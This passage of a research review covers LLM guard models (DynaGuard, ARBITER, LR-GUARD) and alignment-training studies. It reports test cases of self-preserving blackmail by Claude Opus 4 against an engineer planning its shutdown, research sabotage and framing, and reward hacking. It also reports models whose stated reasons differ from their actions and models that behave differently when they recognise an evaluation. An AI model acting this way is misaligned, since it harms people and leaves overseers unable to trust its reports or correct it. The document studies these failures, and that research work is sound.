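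Explanations can also help the model that the guard is checking. The chat model Ministral-8B scored 57.3% on an instruction-following test. When DynaGuard explained each violation it found and Ministral tried again, the score rose to 63.8%. Three other guards brought no improvement, but they could not handle the unfamiliar rules, so better detection may explain much of DynaGuard's advantage. Hoover and colleagues did not test a second attempt after a bare "fail", which would have isolated the value of the explanation.

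### Arguing both sides

The rationales in the dementia study were one-sided because DeepSeek-R1 wrote them to justify labels it already had. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) avoids this with ARBITER, a guard that argues both sides. For example, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous includes the request "How can I not bomb the test at school?" ARBITER would first make the best case that the request is safe (the writer fears failing an exam), then the best case that it is unsafe (the writer has explosives in mind), and then compare the two. It then names the winning side, gives a label, and lists any words that make the prompt unsafe.

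As in STaR, the model that later becomes the guard writes its own training rationales, but it always sees only the prompt, not the label. Some rationales will reach the wrong conclusion, but the verdict that follows them in the training example is always correct. An extra loss term therefore pushes the model's internal representation of the rationale towards that of the correct side.

Three pieces of reasoning before a one-word label create the imbalance that Align was meant to correct. ARBITER similarly averages the loss separately over the reasoning, the winner, the label, the quoted words and the formatting, then takes a weighted sum of the averages. The researchers trained models separately on three datasets and tested each model on all three. Average F1 over the nine results was 78.3 without reasoning, 73.4 with two-sided reasoning and the ordinary loss, and 79.9 with two-sided reasoning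 and the balanced loss.

The 6.5-point difference between the last two figures is good evidence that balancing helps. The 1.6-point lead over the model without reasoning is weaker evidence that reasoning helps, because that model was trained with the ordinary loss. Its label also shared the loss with quoted words and formatting, so balancing might have improved that model too.

### Reconstructing the reasoning afterwards

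ARBITER takes nearly 10 seconds to check one prompt on a data-centre chip. Its successor, LR-GUARD, gives a verdict in half a second. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, replaced the written reasoning with internal activity that the model can compute all at once:

1. The software adds 32 special tokens after the prompt. Eight stand for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the deliberation. They are the same for every prompt and contain no readable text.
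2. The model processes the prompt and these tokens in a single pass, which fills the 32 positions with information about the prompt.
3. It outputs the winner, the label and any unsafe words.
4. If a reviewer asks for the reasoning, a separate set of trained weights, the reconstruction adapter, turns the stored activity into text. This text never returns to the decision.

During training, ARBITER is the teacher. One part of the loss pulls the activity at each group of tokens towards ARBITER's internal representation of the corresponding written argument. Another part trains the verdict, and a third trains the adapter to reproduce ARBITER's text. The third part also updates the guard itself, so the 32 positions have to hold information useful for writing the text.

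LR-GUARD was about as accurate as its teacher, ARBITER. On test data from the same source as the training data, it scored 88.0, 88.9 and 83.7 on the three datasets, compared with ARBITER's 87.2, 89.1 and 82.3. Even with the reconstruction included, LR-GUARD takes 2.8 seconds per prompt, less than a third of ARBITER's time.

The reconstructed text may not explain why LR-GUARD made its decision, because the adapter was trained to reproduce ARBITER's reasoning. The text was close to ARBITER's, with a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89 out of 1, but two texts about the same prompt will usually be similar, and the paper gives no baseline for this.

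One annotator also checked 100 examples. All three parts of ARBITER's reasoning kept their meaning in 72, and the reconstructed deliberation reached the same verdict as the guard in 85. In the other 15, a reviewer who asked why the guard blocked or allowed a prompt would get an argument that does not match the guard's verdict.

The best evidence that the hidden reasoning matters comes from a test in which Islam and colleagues replaced the activity at the 32 positions with activity from another prompt. The guard generally became less confident in the correct verdict when the other prompt had the opposite label, and more confident on average when it had the same label. The 32 positions therefore influence the decision, unlike many written rationales in the faithfulness tests described earlier.

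The swap does not show that the text describes this influence. The adapter can read the prompt as well as the 32 positions, so it could write a plausible argument from the prompt alone. A stronger test would keep the prompt, swap in activity from a prompt with the opposite label, and check whether the verdict and the reconstructed argument both flip. Until someone runs this test, the trace is better evidence of how a verdict can be justified than of what caused it. *RealGuard* (2026), which describes another guard that gives explanations on demand, likewise warns that being useful for review does not make these explanations faithful.

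### Training a model's own conduct

Unlike a guard, which judges text, a model that acts for a user also has to judge its own actions. One test uses a fictional scenario in which a model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. The test measures whether the model blackmails the engineer. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

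Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used such tests in *Teaching Claude Why* to compare kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4. They first generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept only responses in which the model did not take the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of these responses lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

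They then generated new responses to the scenarios with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, much as STaR deletes its hints. The new responses discussed ethics at more length, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

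The experiment compares brief reasons with fuller and better ones. The first set of responses already contained reasons. In one sample response, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The second set was newly generated, and the instruction asked for particular values as well as careful thought. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the post, describes the experiment as rewriting the responses to add deliberation, which incorrectly suggests that the same responses were compared with and without a rationale. The amount of data does not explain the difference, since some comparisons gave similar results with exactly 8,000 responses in each set.

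The "difficult advice" data resemble the tests less, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than people can approve responses. The model declines to name a threshold, explains why operators and regulators should take part in the decision, and suggests automating steps that are easy to reverse.

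Training on 3 million tokens of such advice improved the model's behaviour on the tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. That result is stronger evidence of general improvement than a low score after training on near-copies of the test.

The advice worked well only after Claude revised it. Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this revision, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, about 19 times as high as with it. The unrevised responses also gave reasons for their advice, so including explanations in the training data was not enough. The quality of the explanations, or of the advice they supported, also mattered.

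Kutasov and colleagues wrote these datasets without a hidden reasoning block, so the deliberation is part of the visible answer. They do not report testing how the trained model acts without deliberating first. Its better conduct could therefore come from better reasons it writes before acting, or from weight changes that would also help when it acts without deliberating.

### Explaining the rules before showing the examples

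Training can supply reasons separately from individual examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification, a text that sets out how a model should behave and why. They did this after the models had learned general language and before fine-tuning them on example conversations.

The simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another attributed them to a liking for American things. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on each set, and then both copies were trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

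Hase and Bansal's scheme helps to explain this, because the documents act as a prior:

p(value | examples) ∝ p(examples | value) × p(value)

If both values make the cheese conversations equally probable, the first factor on the right is the same for both. The documents change the second factor, which then determines how the model generalises.

Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested a specification about self-preservation on scenarios like Anthropic's. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions as a percentage.

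| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68 | 54 |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then examples | 5 | 7 |

Training on documents and then on examples without reasoning also worked better than training only on examples with reasoning. So a general explanation given beforehand can replace rationales in the examples, at least with a moderate amount of data. On Qwen3, training on examples with reasoning caught up when given up to 80,000 examples, and both methods came close to zero.

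Another comparison isolated the effect of explaining rules by using three specifications with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one instead added detailed subrules of the same total length as the explanations. Both additions reduced misaligned actions. Explanations were better than subrules at preventing the models from reinterpreting a safety rule in their written reasoning to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

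### When conduct and stated reasons come apart

Most of these results concern what the models did and do not show that the models acted for the reasons they gave. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in which the stated reasons differed from the actual ones.

Their model had to choose a crew for a trading voyage, either by following a charter of fair rules or by maximising profit. It first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that they favoured profit over the charter. After training on this version, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

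The documents are less fragile than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives and every example that could distinguish them favoured profit. By the equation above, 20 examples that are each twice as probable under the profit motive shift the odds by a factor of about a million, which would have been enough to overturn even an ideal learner's strong prior.

In ordinary conversation, the model that chose profit showed about as much knowledge of the charter and support for it as the model that followed the charter. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and still chose the profitable crew. A reviewer who read only a model's stated opinions, or only the first part of its reasoning, would have misjudged how it acted.

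Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar split in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained models on documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as acceptable, to stop models that later learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways. The models spoke more favourably of reward hacking but still became broadly misaligned. However, telling the models directly during the later training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this.

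Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports more success with Gemini 3 Flash. Training on example conversations improved the model's conduct on all four alignment tests, and training on documents improved it on most. But early versions trained on documents got better at listing the desired traits without reliably acting on them. The example conversations also had side effects. After training on one set in which the model sensibly asked for missing details, it asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

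The evidence about conduct is also limited because the developers built or chose the tests, and often the training data, so a low score may partly reflect familiarity with one kind of scenario. After training on scenarios modelled on the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed at a rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 could not have encountered the original test, because its pre-training ended before Anthropic published the test, but a model can suspect it is being tested without having seen the test before. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that new scenarios still lead later models to take harmful actions, and warned that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation.
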